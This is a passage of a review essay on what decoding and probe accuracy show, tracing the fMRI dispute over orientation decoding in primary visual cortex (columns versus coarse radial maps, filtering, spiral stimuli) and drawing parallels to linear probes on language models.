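# Whether a probe's decoding accuracy shows that a network encodes a feature: lessons from the fMRI orientation-decoding dispute

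## What a decoder measures and what its accuracy is taken to show

Decoding is a way of finding out what information a brain region or an artificial neural network contains. A researcher records activity while the system processes many examples, trains a classifier to predict some feature of the examples from that activity, and counts how often the classifier gets new examples right. Neuroscientists call the classifier a decoder, and people who study artificial networks call it a probe. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky point out in *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) that the tool is the same, and that neuroscientists used it first, before several groups brought it to artificial networks around 2016.

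A good score usually leads to a claim about contents. If the classifier can predict the feature, the argument goes, then the system represents the feature. Brain researchers have tested this step hardest on a very simple feature, the tilt of a striped pattern. In 2005 two groups predicted the tilt from scans of people's visual cortex, and their colleagues have argued ever since about what in the scans made it possible. Much of what researchers now claim about the insides of language models depends on the same step, and there too a probe score "has no fixed meaning", in the words of Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*

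### Training and scoring a decoder

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, use the example of two pictures, one of a cat and one of a dog. Someone looks at each picture many times, and each look yields a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, one for every place where the researcher measures activity. A linear decoder multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

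s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

If s is above zero, the decoder outputs "cat", otherwise "dog". Training chooses the weights and the constant b that give the most right answers on a set of labelled recordings. Linear decoders are popular partly because a single neuron further along could compute a similar sum, so their success suggests that the information is in a form the brain could read. The weights are a poor guide to where the information is, because a measurement with no information about the picture can still get a large weight if its noise cancels the noise in an informative one.

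With many weights and few recordings, a decoder can overfit, which means it fits chance patterns in its training data and scores well on that data even when the activity contains no information about the picture. The remedy is to score the decoder only on recordings kept out of training. Brain-imaging researchers mostly do this by leave-one-run-out cross-validation, which *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* (Hebart, Görgen and Haynes, 2015) describes. A scanning session consists of several runs. The researcher trains the decoder on all runs but one, tests it on the run left out, repeats this for every run, and averages the scores. Each run is kept whole because measurements taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is looking at. If a run were split between training and testing, the test data would not be independent of the training data.

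What a decoding score can support depends heavily on how new the test examples are. If a decoder is trained on two pictures and tested on new recordings of the same two, its accuracy shows only that the pictures evoke different responses. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that this is already true in the retina. Using more pictures does not help if the same ones appear in training and testing. A claim about cats and dogs in general requires testing the decoder on cats and dogs it was not trained on.

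### Chance level and shuffled labels

Chance level is the accuracy a guesser reaches without looking at the activity. It is 50% when there are two equally common answers. If four words in five are nouns, someone who always answers "noun" is right 80% of the time, so a probe for nouns has to beat 80%.

Brain decoders often do only slightly better than chance. Hebart and colleagues do not count this against them, since the aim is normally to show that some information is present, not to build a good classifier. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* reports a recent experiment in which two macaques looked at striped patterns tilted either 45 or 135 degrees. A decoder working on scans of primary visual cortex picked the right tilt 66.1% of the time in one animal and 66.5% in the other. In the first animal, accuracy was 60.0% in the next visual area, which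 the researchers counted as above chance, and 57.5% in the area after that, which they did not.

Hebart and colleagues suggest drawing that line with a permutation test. They advise against treating each answer as a coin flip and calculating how often a fair coin would do as well, because cross-validation reuses the same recordings and the resulting scores do not behave like coin flips. In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels, so that a recording made during a 45-degree pattern may now be labelled "135", then trains a fresh decoder on the shuffled data and notes its score. Repeating this many times gives the spread of scores to expect when labels and activity are unrelated. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels did. If 20 of 1,000 shuffles score that high, p is 0.02. *Dual-format attentional template during preparation in human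 visual cortex*, a typical case, shuffled the training labels 1,000 times for each person and brain area, and required the real accuracy, averaged over the group, to exceed 95% of the shuffled results.

A decoder that passes has shown that the labels and the activity are statistically related. The test leaves open what relates them.

### Voxels, columns and the map of the visual field

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into blocks called voxels, usually 2 to 3 mm wide, and yields one number per voxel at each moment. These numbers are the x's in the decoder's sum, and each pools the activity of many cells. *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*, a review of high-resolution fMRI, puts the density of grey matter at roughly 50,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a 2 mm voxel full of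 grey matter would hold about 400,000 and a 3 mm voxel more than a million.

The orientation experiments concern primary visual cortex, or V1, the first cortical stage of visual processing. Its neurons are arranged at two very different scales. At the large scale, they form a retinotopic map, in which neighbouring places in the visual field activate neighbouring tissue, so the left and right edges of a picture drive different parts of V1. At the small scale, neurons that prefer the same orientation cluster in columns less than a millimetre across. *Framing orientation selectivity* (de Lange and Ekman, 2018) reports that columns for different orientations sit side by side and repeat every 0.5 to 1 mm.

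A voxel is thus wide enough to span several complete sets of columns. If it sampled them evenly, it would respond about equally to every tilt, and a decoder could not tell the tilts apart. Since decoding succeeds, some difference between tilts must remain after pooling. That difference might come from columns that voxels happen to sample unevenly or from a coarser pattern across the retinotopic map, and we can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

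Everyone in this dispute accepts that V1 neurons respond to orientation, which physiologists knew from recordings of single cells long before anyone trained a decoder on a scan. They disagree about whether the decoder's success was evidence for it. Orientation is a useful case because the conclusion is known to be true on other grounds, so researchers can examine the inference by itself.

### Layers in place of voxels

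A language model turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). As *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes, the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and assigns each token a vector. A series of layers then updates every vector based on the surrounding text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

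A layer's activations are the numbers in these vectors at that layer, and they correspond to the voxel pattern. A linear probe applies the same kind of weighted sum to them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are the fitted weights and constants, and g turns the result into a prediction, such as a probability for each part of speech.

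Networks are far easier to study than brains in some respects. A researcher can read every activation exactly, without scanner noise or pooling over a million cells, and can also change an activation and observe the effect on the output. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this precision as a way around some of the pitfalls of brain decoding. But it doesn't make a probe's score easier to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score depends not only on the layer's contents but also on the probe, the labelled data used to train and test it, the network, and the network's training data.

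### Decodable, encoded, used

This report distinguishes three claims about a feature. A feature is *decodable* if a classifier can predict it from the system's activity better than chance. It is *encoded* if the activity still changes with the feature when the things correlated with the feature are held fixed. It is *used* if the system's later processing depends on it.

Temperature in a house illustrates the difference between information that is decodable, encoded and used. The house gets cold at night, so the temperature can be predicted fairly well from the hall clock. Temperature is therefore decodable from the clock, but the clock does not encode it. If someone lights a fire at midnight, the prediction fails because the room warms up and the clock is unaffected. A wall thermometer does encode the temperature and would register the fire, but its reading has no effect on the heating.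 Only the thermostat's sensor is both accurate and connected to the boiler, so warming it with a hand turns the heating off.

*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues, 2016) argues that most imaging studies measure what an experimenter can read from brain activity, while the question for neuroscience is what the rest of the brain can read from it. Suppose a neuron fires strongly every time an object appears, but its firing rate never influences anything else. That rate is not part of the brain's code for the object, however well an experimenter can use it to predict the object.

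The difference between a feature being decodable and being encoded gets less attention than the difference between being encoded and being used, and the usual vocabulary tends to hide it. Barez and colleagues list "P is encoded" among the claims that a probe can properly support, and they warn mostly about claims of use. But they also point out that a probe for parts of speech may be picking up word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. In that case the probe has shown only that part of speech is decodable. The orientation dispute was almost entirely about whether decoding a feature shows that it is encoded.

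### How a score can beat chance without the feature

The decoder may learn the task itself. Suppose a layer's activations identify which word the network is reading but contain nothing about grammar. A flexible enough probe can still label parts of speech by memorising each word's label during training ("table" is a noun, "eat" is a verb). Testing on new sentences does not expose this, because they contain many of the same words. Ivanova and colleagues explain that neuroscientists call a related problem "decoding from the retina". Processing cannot add information about the input, so whatever a decoder can extract from a late stage of processing, a powerful enough decoder can also extract from an early one. Such a decoder can extract object identity from the eye, even though the eye does not recognise objects.

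*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an experiment on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. The network had learned nothing, yet when it was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe on its layers still predicted better than chance whether each sentence was positive or negative. Presumably the random weights scrambled the information about the words without erasing it, and the probe learned to link that information to sentiment.

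A decoder may also predict the label from a correlated property, or confound. Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, describes a medical sample in which most of the patients are men and most of the healthy volunteers are women. A classifier that detects only sex, not the disease, will do very well on held-out people from the same sample but badly in the general population. De Lange and Ekman warn of a similar problem with striped patterns, where the interaction between the stripes and the frame around them could produce something like orientation tuning in neurons that do not process orientation.

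Finally, the measurement can add structure of its own. If an experimenter always shows one tilt early in a run and the other late, and the scanner's signal drifts the same way in every run, a decoder can tell the tilts apart by the drift. Testing the decoder on a run left out of training doesn't prevent this, because the same drift occurs in that run. Processing a network's recorded activations can also add structure. The random-BERT demonstration, like many probing studies, used the average of the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. Averages over many tokens tend to vary less than averages over few, so a probe could in principle recover sentence length from the average even if no single vector contained it.

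A permutation test excludes none of these. Shuffling cuts the link between the labels and the activity, but it also cuts every link between the labels and anything else: the patients' sex, the drift, the identity of the word. The shuffled scores settle around chance and the real score, whatever produced it, stands above them. A stored list of words also fails on shuffled data, since the same word now has different labels in different places. (Control tasks, which give each word one random label and keep it, are an attempt to close that particular hole.)

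A stricter version of the test accounts for confounds. Chaibub Neto shuffles labels only among cases with the same value of the confound, such as men with men and women with women, which preserves the link between label and confound. In one of his simulations, the label had no effect on the measurements, but a confound that did affect them had a correlation of 0.6 with the label. The classifier scored about 0.75, where guessing gives 0.5, but this was not significantly better than its scores under the restricted shuffles (p = 0.59). Neuroscientists use this method too. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, for example, shuffled correct and incorrect trials separately when the two were balanced.

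The restricted test works only if someone has thought of the confound and recorded it, and only if the label sometimes differs between cases with the same value of the confound. If every patient were a man and every volunteer a woman, shuffling labels within each sex would change nothing. Orientation is close to this extreme. Every presentation of a given tilt in a given frame has the same edges, so shuffling can't separate tilt from edges, and the experimenter has to change the stimulus or the signal instead. Probing a network can run into the same difficulty when the input text already reveals the label. In both fields, researchers then have to work out which alternative explanations each further test can exclude.

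## Averaging, removing and filtering the brain signal

The two papers that began the orientation dispute appeared together in May 2005. Both groups decoded the tilt of a striped pattern, or grating, using ordinary scanners and 3 mm voxels, and proposed that the decoder picked up traces of orientation columns. Later researchers tested that explanation by altering the recorded signal and retraining the decoder to see how well it still performed. They averaged voxels together, removed components they suspected or filtered the signal by spatial scale.

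### The 2005 experiments

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four people gratings at eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, in 16-second blocks. The stripes filled a ring around the point where the person was looking. They flashed on and off and shifted at random with each flash, so no spot on the screen was reliably brighter for one orientation than for another. A linear decoder classified each block as one of the eight orientations, using 400 voxels from V1 and the neighbouring area V2. Its root-mean-square error ranged from 17.9 to 31.2 degrees across the four people, compared with about 53 for guessing. Most of its mistakes were to a neighbouring orientation.

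The same decoder did poorly on the pixels of the gratings, because the gratings were shifted at random and a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses could not distinguish their orientations. It succeeded when the images were first passed through simulated orientation filters resembling V1 neurons. So its success on the brain signal did not come just from a copy of the picture laid out on the cortex.

*Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli from activity in human primary visual cortex* (Haynes and Rees, 2005) tested only two orientations, 45 degrees to the left and to the right. Decoding from a single image of V1 was correct about 60% of the time with the best voxel and about 80% with 20 to 50 voxels together. Accuracy was lower in the next two visual areas, V2 and V3. In a second experiment, a rapidly alternating mask hid the tilt from the participants. They named it correctly 50.3% of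 the time, which is chance level, while the decoder reached about 57% from V1.

Kamitani and Tong suggested that columns are laid out slightly irregularly, so each voxel by chance contains more columns that prefer some orientations than others. Uneven blood supply could have the same effect. They simulated a row of columns sampled by large voxels that shifted slightly from trial to trial to mimic head movement. The decoder failed when the columns were perfectly regular, but with small irregularities it did about as well as on the real scans. Haynes and Rees ran a simulation based on published maps of monkey cortex and also found that 3 mm voxels should have moderate orientation preferences. These simulations show only that columns could produce the decoding result.

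This fine-scale account attracted attention because it suggested that fMRI could be used to study structures smaller than a voxel. *Imaging orientation selectivity* (Boynton, 2005), a commentary on the two papers, pointed out that signals from columns might already be present in every existing fMRI data set. If so, researchers could use decoders to study such structures all over the brain.

### How uneven sampling produces a preference

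A 3 mm voxel lying flat on the cortex covers 9 square millimetres, which is room for 36 columns half a millimetre across. Suppose that every column prefers either 45 or 135 degrees, and adds 3 units to the voxel's signal for its preferred tilt and 1 unit for the other. If there are 18 columns of each kind, the voxel's signal is 18 × 3 + 18 × 1 = 72 units for both tilts. If 19 columns prefer 45 degrees and 17 prefer 135, the signal is:

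45 degrees: 19 × 3 + 17 × 1 = 74 units

135 degrees: 19 × 1 + 17 × 3 = 70 units

The voxel now has a weak preference for 45 degrees, with an average signal 4 units higher for that orientation than for the other and a midpoint of 72. Suppose noise gives each measurement a standard deviation of 8 units. The best rule is to answer "45" whenever the signal is above 72. The average for each orientation is only 2 units from that boundary, a quarter of a standard deviation, so the rule is right about 60% of the time.

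With 25 such voxels, some preferring 45 degrees and some 135, and independent noise in each, a linear decoder can give the two groups weights of opposite sign so their preferences add up. The signal grows 25-fold but the noise only 5-fold (the square root of 25). The averages are now 1.25 standard deviations from the boundary, and accuracy rises to 89%. Haynes and Rees saw a similar but smaller rise, as expected, because noise is partly correlated across real voxels and the 60% they reported came from their best voxel, not a typical one.

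Only the first step of this calculation depends on columns. If a voxel preferred 45 degrees by 4 units because most cells in that part of V1 slightly preferred 45 degrees, the decoder would be just as accurate.

### A coarse map of orientation

The main rival explanation was radial bias, a preference for stripes that point toward the centre of gaze. A voxel representing the area directly above the centre of gaze would respond most to vertical stripes, and one representing the area directly to the right would respond most to horizontal stripes. The preferred orientation would therefore change smoothly across the retinotopic map.

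Both 2005 papers considered radial bias. Haynes and Rees compared the parts of the ring where the stripes pointed toward the centre with the parts where they ran across that direction, and found no difference in orientation bias. Kamitani and Tong sorted voxels into 16 sectors by their direction from the centre of gaze, and set the average response of every sector to the same value on every trial. The decoder's error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, so they concluded that most of the information was local. But equalising the sector averages is a weak way to remove a radial bias, because if one voxel in a sector has a strong bias and another a weak one, the difference between them still changes with orientation.

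Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) measured the bias directly, with 2 mm voxels, in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*. Their main experiment had only three participants, all co-authors. Each watched a grating turn repeatedly through 16 orientations, changing every 1.5 seconds and completing a half turn every 24 seconds. A voxel that prefers one orientation should respond in a wave with the same 24-second period, and the timing of the wave's peak (its phase) gives the preferred orientation. In a separate session, two checkerboard wedges on opposite sides of the centre of gaze rotated on the same schedule. The phase of a voxel's response to the wedges gave its angular position, which is the direction from the centre of gaze to the part of the visual field it responds to.

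Across voxels in V1, preferred orientation correlated with angular position at 0.52, with values between 0.40 and 0.65 in each person. The correlation was 0.78 among the half of the voxels with the clearest orientation responses. The map remained when the researchers blurred the edges of the ring, although it was unclear near the centre of gaze.

A coarse map would also explain one of Kamitani and Tong's own results. They trained a decoder on one day's scans and tested it on scans of the same person made 31 or 40 days later, and it did almost as well as it did within a day. They took this as a sign that the orientation signals were stable. Freeman and colleagues argue that it is evidence against columns as the source of those signals, because the exact sample of columns in a voxel would change between sessions, while a smooth map would look nearly the same.

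### Filtering by spatial scale

The information should be in fine differences between neighbouring voxels if it comes from columns, and in gradual changes across many voxels if it comes from a map. Filtering seems like a way to separate the two. A low-pass filter blurs the scan by replacing each voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it. A high-pass filter subtracts the blurred scan from the original, which leaves the fine differences.

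In 2010, Op de Beeck found that decoding still worked after blurring and argued that decoding therefore did not rely on columns. The same year, Swisher and colleagues found that blurring made decoding worse and that decoding still worked well after high-pass filtering. They concluded instead that decoding relied on irregularities in the columns and their blood supply.

Kamitani and Sawahata (2010), in *Spatial smoothing hurts localization but not information*, disputed Op de Beeck's inference. Fine-scale information can survive a blur because blurred voxels are overlapping averages, and a linear decoder can recover much of the difference between two neighbouring voxels by giving them weights of opposite sign.

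Freeman and colleagues showed that the opposite inference also fails. They applied both kinds of filter to their orientation data and got the same results as Swisher's group. They then filtered the wedge data and decoded which of 16 positions the wedges occupied, and the results were nearly identical. Position decoding does not depend on columns, yet it also got worse with blurring and still worked after high-pass filtering.

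This happens because a large map also contains fine detail. Angular position changes steadily across V1 and then reverses at the border with V2, so it forms roughly a triangle wave. A triangle wave is the sum of a sine wave at its own frequency, a second at three times that frequency with 1/9 the amplitude, a third at five times the frequency with 1/25 the amplitude, and so on. Irregularities in how the map lies on the cortex add more fine detail. A high-pass filter keeps this detail, and a decoder can use it.

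### Averaging voxels by map position

Freeman and colleagues wanted a test based on the cortex's map of the visual field, not just on distance across the cortex. They sorted voxels into bins by angular position, averaged the orientation responses within each bin, and trained the decoder on the averages. Averaging should largely cancel preferences due to chance samples of columns, which differ from voxel to voxel, but preserve radial bias, which voxels at the same angle share.

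For comparison, they sorted the voxels at random into the same number of bins. With many bins there was little averaging, and decoding worked well either way. As the number of bins fell, accuracy dropped to chance with random bins but stayed well above chance with map-based bins, even when there were very few. They concluded that the coarse map was *sufficient* for decoding.

Voxels at the same angle are often close together on the cortex, so binning them by angle partly amounts to local blurring. Orientation preferences might survive this blurring if neighbouring voxels simply had similar preferences, with no radial pattern. Larsson, Harrison and colleagues (2017) tested this possibility with five new participants in *Spatial scale and distribution of neurovascular signals underlying decoding of orientation and eye-of-origin from fMRI data*. In V1, binning by angle again preserved orientation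 decoding better than random binning. Binning by distance from the centre of gaze, which also groups neighbours, gave no such advantage, so the radial pattern itself seems to matter.

This is good evidence that a decoder can work from the coarse map alone, but it doesn't show whether columns add anything when the decoder has all the voxels.

### Removing the map

To find out whether the coarse map was also *necessary*, Freeman and colleagues subtracted it from each voxel's signal. Let y be the voxel's response over time to the turning grating, and let x be a sine wave with the same period, peaking when the voxel's angular position says a radial bias should peak. The signal that remains is:

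r = y − ((y · x) / (x · x)) x

The dot means multiplying the two series point by point and adding up the results. The fraction measures how much of x is in y, and the formula subtracts that much of x from y. For example, with four time points, let x = (1, 0, −1, 0) and y = (5, 2, −3, −4). Then y · x = 8 and x · x = 2, so the formula subtracts 4x and leaves r = (1, 2, 1, −4). This remainder contains none of x, but it keeps the other two waves in y unchanged: one that peaks a quarter of a cycle later than x, and a faster one with two peaks per cycle.

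Before removal, the decoder picked the right orientation out of 16 in 54% of cases, compared with about 6% for guessing. After removal, it was right in 20%. Subtracting any wave would lower accuracy somewhat, so the researchers also shuffled the angular positions among voxels and removed waves with those random phases. That lowered accuracy only to 43%.

The 43% helps show whether radial bias contributed to the decoding. Removing a wave of random phase takes away, on average, half the power of a voxel's response at the stimulus frequency. If orientation preferences were unrelated to the map, removing the map should have lowered accuracy about as much as removing random waves. It lowered accuracy far more, so radial bias clearly contributed.

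But 20% is still more than three times chance. Either the signal contained other orientation information, or the removal was incomplete. Some map signal is bound to remain, because the estimates of angular position contain errors. One full wave covers 180 degrees of position, so a 15-degree error in position is a 30-degree error in phase, which leaves half the height of the radial wave (sin 30° = 0.5).

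Freeman and colleagues estimated how much decoding could remain because the position map was removed imperfectly. Two participants repeated the wedge session on another day. The researchers added noise to the new data until position decoding was as accurate as orientation decoding had been, then removed the map measured on the first day. The remaining accuracy was the baseline for imperfect removal. The 20% accuracy that remained for orientation fell within the baseline's range, so the researchers concluded that the coarse map explained essentially all of the orientation decoding.

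### The dispute over the baseline

Pratte, Sy and colleagues, including Tong and Swisher, challenged this conclusion in *Radial bias is not necessary for orientation decoding* (2016). They first repeated the procedure with four people and got the same result. Orientation accuracy after removal was 26%, no higher than the baseline (p = 0.81). They then argued that the baseline was too high.

The wedges have sharp edges and enter and leave each place abruptly, so a voxel's response to them is a narrower bump than a sine wave. This bump also contains waves at two and three times the basic frequency. The removal formula takes out only the basic wave, and a decoder can still work out the position from the rest. The response to the turning grating is much closer to a pure sine wave, so removal leaves less behind. The baseline therefore included leftover signal that the orientation data barely had.

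When Pratte and colleagues removed the faster waves from the wedge data too, the baseline fell and orientation accuracy was significantly above it (p < 0.001 for the group). The same happened when they left the analysis unchanged but softened the edges of the wedges.

Pratte and colleagues also objected to the turning stimulus itself. Each moment in its 24-second cycle corresponds to one tilt, so the blood response, which lasts many seconds, smears the signal over orientation as well as time. A voxel that responds to two tilts 90 degrees apart would peak every 12 seconds, too fast for the blood response to follow well. Uneven samples of columns could easily produce such double preferences, and the fast cycle would tend to erase them while preserving a single broad preference like radial bias. When they slowed the cycle to 72 seconds and kept the original wedges and analysis, orientation decoding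 after removal was again above the baseline.

I think the first objection is more damaging, because the original conclusion depended entirely on the leftover signal matching the baseline. But even with a corrected baseline, we could conclude only that something other than the removed wave carries orientation information.

### Voxels with more than one preferred tilt

To look for other sources, Pratte and colleagues replaced the rotating grating with one that kept a fixed orientation for each 16-second block, so that orientation was no longer tied to time. They showed it to four people and fitted curves with one, two or three peaks to each voxel's responses, penalizing the more flexible curves. Radial bias should produce a single peak. Single-peaked curves fitted best in about a third of V1 voxels, and more complex curves fitted best in nearly all the rest. In 95% of voxels, a curve that allowed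 two peaks also predicted held-out data better than a single-peaked one.

This does not show that the rest comes from columns, because Pratte and colleagues also list other coarse biases as possible sources, such as a stronger response to horizontal and vertical stripes than to oblique ones. That preference has two peaks even if columns contribute nothing.

*Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) gives more direct evidence of local variation. It reports that 2 mm voxels with reliably opposite preferences are mixed together within a small patch of V1 that handles part of one quarter of the visual field. Either set of voxels was enough to decode orientation. A map that changes smoothly across the whole of V1 can't easily produce this pattern, though both columns and uneven blood vessels might contribute to it.

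### Decoding which eye saw the stripes

Larsson and colleagues found a case where the fine-scale account makes a clearer prediction. V1 has columns for the two eyes as well as for orientation, but physiologists have found neither eye columns nor neurons driven by only one eye beyond V1. If decoders rely on columns, they should decode which eye saw a grating much less accurately from V2 and V3 than from V1.

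The researchers showed gratings to one eye at a time and decoded both the eye and the orientation from the same scans. Accuracy for the eye was not significantly lower in V2 and V3 than in V1. A coarse pattern could explain this. In four of the five participants, V1 voxels on each side of the brain tended to favour the eye on the opposite side, and averaging voxels within each half of the visual field preserved decoding better than averaging them at random. The eye preferences in V2 and V3 resembled those in V1, which suggests that these areas inherit them through their input.

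A researcher who knew only the accuracies might have concluded that V2 and V3 have their own eye columns. The experiment is weaker evidence about orientation in V1, because V1 does have orientation columns, which could contribute to the decoding alongside a coarse bias.

### What removing a component can prove

Larsson and colleagues also tried removal, and their results were ambiguous. In the voxels they used for their other tests, subtracting the part of the response that varied with angular position made little difference to orientation decoding, except in V2. It made more difference when they kept only the most responsive voxels. They thought incomplete removal was the more likely reason for the small effect, partly because Freeman and colleagues had found the map necessary for decoding, but Pratte and colleagues had already disputed that finding.

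If accuracy falls more after removing a suspected component than after removing a random one, the component was probably helping the decoder. The size of the fall is harder to interpret, because some voxels will have a column-based preference that happens to match their radial bias, and the formula removes both. A small fall also doesn't show that the component carried little information, since the decoder can use another source that carries the same information.

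Decoding accuracy that remains after removing one source of signal is evidence of another source only if it exceeds what incomplete removal would leave. Testing this requires a baseline whose residual signal resembles that in the real data, and the 2011 analysis had difficulty meeting this requirement.

Removing the component also doesn't show where it came from. Freeman and colleagues suggest that radial bias may begin in the eye, where some cells have branches that stretch toward the centre of gaze. But if the edges of the grating produced a signal with the same radial pattern, it would have the same phase, and the formula would subtract it along with any true orientation preference. Researchers had to change the stimulus to separate the two signals.

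## Stimuli balanced to cancel the known biases

Experimenters can also control for a suspected bias through the choice of stimuli, without subtracting it from the recorded signal. They pick two patterns that should produce equal responses under that bias and check whether a decoder can still tell them apart. If decoding depends entirely on radial bias, it should fail for two patterns whose lines are equally far from the radial direction at every point in the visual field.

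### Why spirals cancel a radial bias

Two ordinary gratings do not cancel the known biases. A radial bias favours stripes that point straight at the centre of gaze. Up and to the right of the centre, these are stripes tilted 45 degrees to the right, and up and to the left, they are stripes tilted 45 degrees to the left.

A pair of logarithmic spirals does meet the condition. The line of such a spiral follows r = e^(bφ), where r is the distance from the centre of gaze and φ is the direction from the centre, measured counter-clockwise from the right. The line crosses the radial direction at an angle ψ, where:

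tan ψ = r / (dr/dφ) = 1/b

Neither r nor φ appears in the result, so the angle is the same all along the line. With b = 1, the spiral opens counter-clockwise and its line is 45 degrees to one side of radial. With b = −1, it opens clockwise and its line is 45 degrees to the other side. The table gives the orientations at four places, where 0° is horizontal and 90° is vertical.

| Place in the visual field | Radial orientation | Counter-clockwise spiral | Clockwise spiral |
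|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0° | 45° | 135° |
| Upper right | 45° | 90° | 0° |
| Above | 90° | 135° | 45° |
| Upper left | 135° | 0° | 90° |

The two spirals are at right angles to each other everywhere, so they differ as much as two orientations can. But each is 45 degrees from radial. Suppose that a voxel's response to orientation θ is

m + A cos 2(θ − p)

where p is the voxel's preferred orientation, m its average response and A the strength of the preference. If p is the radial orientation, θ − p is 45 degrees for one spiral and −45 degrees for the other. The cosine is zero both times, and the voxel responds with m to both.

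Mannion, McDonald and Clifford tried this in *Discrimination of the local orientation structure of spiral Glass patterns* (2009). A Glass pattern is a field of paired dots, and the line joining each pair sets the local orientation. Their decoder identified the spiral's direction (clockwise or counter-clockwise) more often than chance from responses in V1, V2, V3 and V3A/B. They concluded that voxels can respond selectively to orientation without any influence of radial bias. When Freeman and colleagues reported that decoding required the coarse map, Clifford, Mannion and colleagues cited the spiral results against that claim in *Are coarse-scale orientation maps really necessary for orientation decoding?* (2011).

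### Cutting the patterns into tiles

Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, compared spirals with gratings in 18 people, using 2 mm voxels. They also worried that the coherent shape of a grating or spiral could affect V1 in ways that balancing does not address. Attention might spread along the stripes that lead outward from the centre of gaze, or higher visual areas that respond to whole shapes might send signals back to V1. Either could create a coarse pattern in V1 that reflects how people see the shape rather than how V1 neurons respond to local lines.

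To break up the shapes, the researchers divided the ring containing the pattern into 36 tiles (3 rings by 12 wedges) and swapped every second tile between the two gratings, and likewise between the two spirals. The two images in each new pair still differ by 90 degrees in every tile, but each is now a patchwork, and the two look alike overall. Thirteen other people arranged small copies of the images by similarity and judged the two images in a swapped pair more alike than the two in an original pair.

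Decoding from V1 worked for all four pairs:

| Pair | Accuracy in V1 |
|---|---|
| Gratings | 77% |
| Spirals | 69% |
| Patch-swapped gratings | 64% |
| Patch-swapped spirals | 62% |

The average V1 response was about the same for each type of stimulus, between 2.02% and 2.16% above baseline, so response strength doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. The result for spirals contradicts a purely radial account. But accuracy was significantly lower for spirals than for gratings, as expected if radial bias helps the decoder when the stimuli don't cancel it.

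The swapped pairs show that decoding does not need two different overall shapes. But they do not test for radial bias, because in most tiles one of the two swapped gratings is still closer to radial than the other. A radial map would turn this difference into a checkerboard of stronger and weaker responses across V1, which a decoder could use. Swapping did shrink the radial preference, which moved the response up or down by about 0.025 percentage points with whole gratings but only about 0.003 with swapped ones. If the preference were a fixed property of V1 neurons, swapping tiles should have rearranged the map without shrinking the preference. Alink and colleagues suggest that the coherent shape produces part of the map, but acknowledge that small eye movements would have a similar effect by blurring neighbouring tiles together.

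The claim about global maps in their title rests mainly on another analysis. They split V1 into 36 patches to match the tiles, subtracted each patch's average from its voxels, and found no significant drop in accuracy. Alink and colleagues themselves explained in 2017 why this result does not establish that the information lies within patches. Voxels differ in sensitivity because some contain mostly grey matter and others mostly white matter. Suppose all the neurons in a patch favour one grating by 4 units, and two voxels pick this up at 1.5 and 0.5 times its strength. The voxels' preferences are then 6 and 2 units, with an average of 4. Subtracting the average leaves +2 and −2, as if the voxels had opposite preferences. The decoder can use that difference even though all the neurons in the patch have the same preference.

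### A vertical preference near the centre of gaze

Freeman, Heeger and Merriam replied in 2013 that spirals cancel a coarse bias only if it is exactly radial across the whole visual field. They scanned three people, one of them an author, with both gratings and spirals. Most voxels representing locations more than 5 degrees from the centre of gaze preferred radial orientations, but most of those representing locations closer in preferred near-vertical orientations, whatever the location's direction from the centre.

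The response formula shows why this matters. For a voxel that prefers vertical, p is 90 degrees, and the response to the counter-clockwise spiral minus the response to the clockwise one comes to:

2A sin 2φ

With a vertical preference, the difference in response between the two spirals is positive in the upper right and lower left of the visual field and negative in the other two quarters. A radial bias of the same strength produces the same difference between right-tilted and left-tilted gratings. A smooth vertical preference can therefore make spirals as decodable as a smooth radial preference makes gratings, without any contribution from columns.

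One of the three participants had this arrangement of spiral preferences, quarter by quarter. The other two also had coarse patterns, though not always the same one. Freeman's group decoded the spirals from each hemisphere separately, with 96% accuracy. They then averaged all the voxels that represented the same quarter of the visual field, which left two numbers for each hemisphere, and accuracy was still 81%. Averaging voxels at random instead reduced accuracy to 61%, and in five of the six hemispheres it was not significantly above chance.

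They also tried to predict which spiral each voxel would prefer. They took the voxel's response to each of 16 orientations from the grating scans, and its position in the visual field from a separate mapping session. They then worked out each spiral's orientation at that position, used the grating responses to estimate how strongly the voxel would respond to each spiral, and subtracted one estimate from the other. Predicted and measured preferences correlated at 0.38, 0.46 and 0.39 in the three people. Given the measurement noise, even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.65.

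The correlation is good evidence that voxels respond to local orientation in much the same way whether the lines belong to a grating or a spiral, which counts against explanations based on the overall shape. But it provides little evidence about the scale of the source, because the same correlation would appear under the fine-scale account. A voxel that happened to contain more columns preferring 45 degrees would respond more to 45-degree gratings and to whichever spiral had that orientation at the voxel's position. The case for a coarse source therefore depends on the averages over quarters of the visual field.

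In the commentary *The basis of orientation decoding in human primary visual cortex*, Maloney accepted that the study suggests coarse biases are sufficient for decoding, but considered it an open question whether they are necessary.

### Moving the voxels

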